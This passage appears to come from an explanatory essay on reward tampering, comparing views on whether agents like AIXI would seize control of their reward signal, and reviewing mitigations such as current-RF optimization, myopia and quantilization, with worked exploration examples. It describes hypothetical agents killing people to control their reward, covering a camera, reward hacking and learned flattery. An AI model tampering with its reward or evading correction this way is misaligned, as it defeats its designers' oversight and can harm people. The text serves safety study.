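Turner accepts the conclusion for AIXI, the idealised planner that explicitly maximises reward. He says AIXI would kill people and then control its own reward forever, but he doubts that real systems will resemble it. He and Cohen therefore disagree mainly about which kind of learner advanced AI will be like. A policy gradient learner doesn't have to hold hypotheses about its reward or plan tests, so the second assumption can fail for it. But it could learn to do both if that helped with its tasks, as some agents learn to explore by training on many problems.

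Even for AIXI, the conclusion is less certain than Turner suggests. AIXI stops exploring at some point, and a prior under which any unusual action leads to disaster would keep it from testing the signal. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent is more predictable because it has to try everything, so it will eventually take control of the signal unless it stops getting opportunities.

Designers could also try to make the third assumption false. An agent completely certain of the task hypothesis would have no reason to hold up the card. But that certainty could make it worse at unfamiliar tasks, where doing well requires considering several interpretations of its past rewards.

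In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose *current-RF (reward function) optimization*, in which an agent judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function. Suppose the function counts tidy rooms. Tidying ten rooms scores 10, while rewriting the function to always return 100 scores 0 because no rooms get tidied. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing the function. This does not stop the agent from changing the function's input, as the card does, so designers need a separate safeguard against that.

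Cohen and colleagues discuss five other approaches and their main concerns about each, including these four. *Myopia* limits how far ahead the agent plans, which in the example raises the threshold for testing from 2.4 to 20 per cent. It would also make the agent worse at long tasks. *Imitation learning* has the agent copy people instead of maximising reward, so it has no reason to seize a signal unless the people it copies would. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers people's goals from their behaviour. A *risk-averse* agent gives more weight to bad outcomes, so it may leave the camera alone if it thinks interfering could go badly.

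*Quantilization* limits how hard the agent optimises. The agent chooses at random among the best few per cent of the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take, instead of taking the best action it can find. If that source would tamper with the signal once in a million choices, an agent that chooses among the top 1 per cent will tamper at most once in 10,000 choices. This limit holds however well the agent searches, but the agent gives up any good action that the source would almost never take.

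### When better exploration helps and when it harms

A learner may find or miss the top-scoring action, and its designers may or may not want that action, which allows four outcomes:

| | Learner finds the top-scoring action | Learner misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal ranks the wanted action first** | It does what the designers want | It keeps doing something worse |
| **Signal ranks another action first** | It reliably does something the designers don't want | It may do what they want by luck, or something else they don't want |

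Better exploration moves a learner from the right column to the left. This helps in the top row, unless exploring leads the learner into a trap, but it can do harm in the bottom row.

Suppose two treatments have mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, and a learner that explores poorly settles on the lower-scoring one in 21 per cent of runs. If the reward is 1 for each cure, a learner that always finds the higher-scoring treatment raises the average cure rate from 0.658 to 0.7. Now suppose the reward is the earlier signal that favoured a painkiller, and that the painkiller (the 0.7 treatment) cures 20 per cent of patients while the other cures 60 per cent. The same improvement in exploration then lowers the average cure rate from 0.284 to 0.2.

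A designer who is unsure about the signal can weigh the two cases. Let $s$ be the probability that the signal ranks the wanted action first, $G$ the gain from finding that action if it does, and $L$ the loss from finding the top-scoring action if it does not. If the improvement in exploration is equally large in both cases, it is worthwhile on average when

$$s\,G > (1-s)\,L.$$

For the treatments, $G$ is 0.2 and $L$ is 0.4, so the designer should be more than two thirds sure of the signal. If $L$ were 100 times as large as $G$, the designer would have to be more than 99 per cent sure.

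Researchers disagree about how large $L$ can get. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers don't want, have been benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that sufficiently capable systems pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment will tend to cause catastrophes. Silver and Sutton would let the reward change when people show concern, and they expect this to happen before an agent turns all of the Earth's resources into paperclips, the standard example. The two positions conflict only if an agent can do serious damage before anyone corrects it, or can prevent the correction.

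The tampering argument also implies that a system can move from the top row to the bottom row even if its signal doesn't change. The magic box ranks actions correctly as long as the agent can't reach the camera. Once the agent can reach it, covering the camera becomes the top-scoring action. Designers therefore have to reconsider the signal whenever they give an agent new abilities.

Poor exploration is also an unreliable safeguard in the bottom row. When there are thousands of possible actions, a learner that misses the top-scoring one is unlikely to settle on the one its designers want. It can still learn unwanted behaviour that is common from the start, such as flattery.

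Designers who don't trust the reward signal can still benefit from good exploration by letting the agent explore in a simulation where its actions can't do harm. If it finds an unwanted way to score well, they can correct the signal before deployment, which takes less work than asking people about every possible action in advance. The test is limited to what the simulation includes, so if there is no camera in it, designers won't learn whether the agent would cover one.
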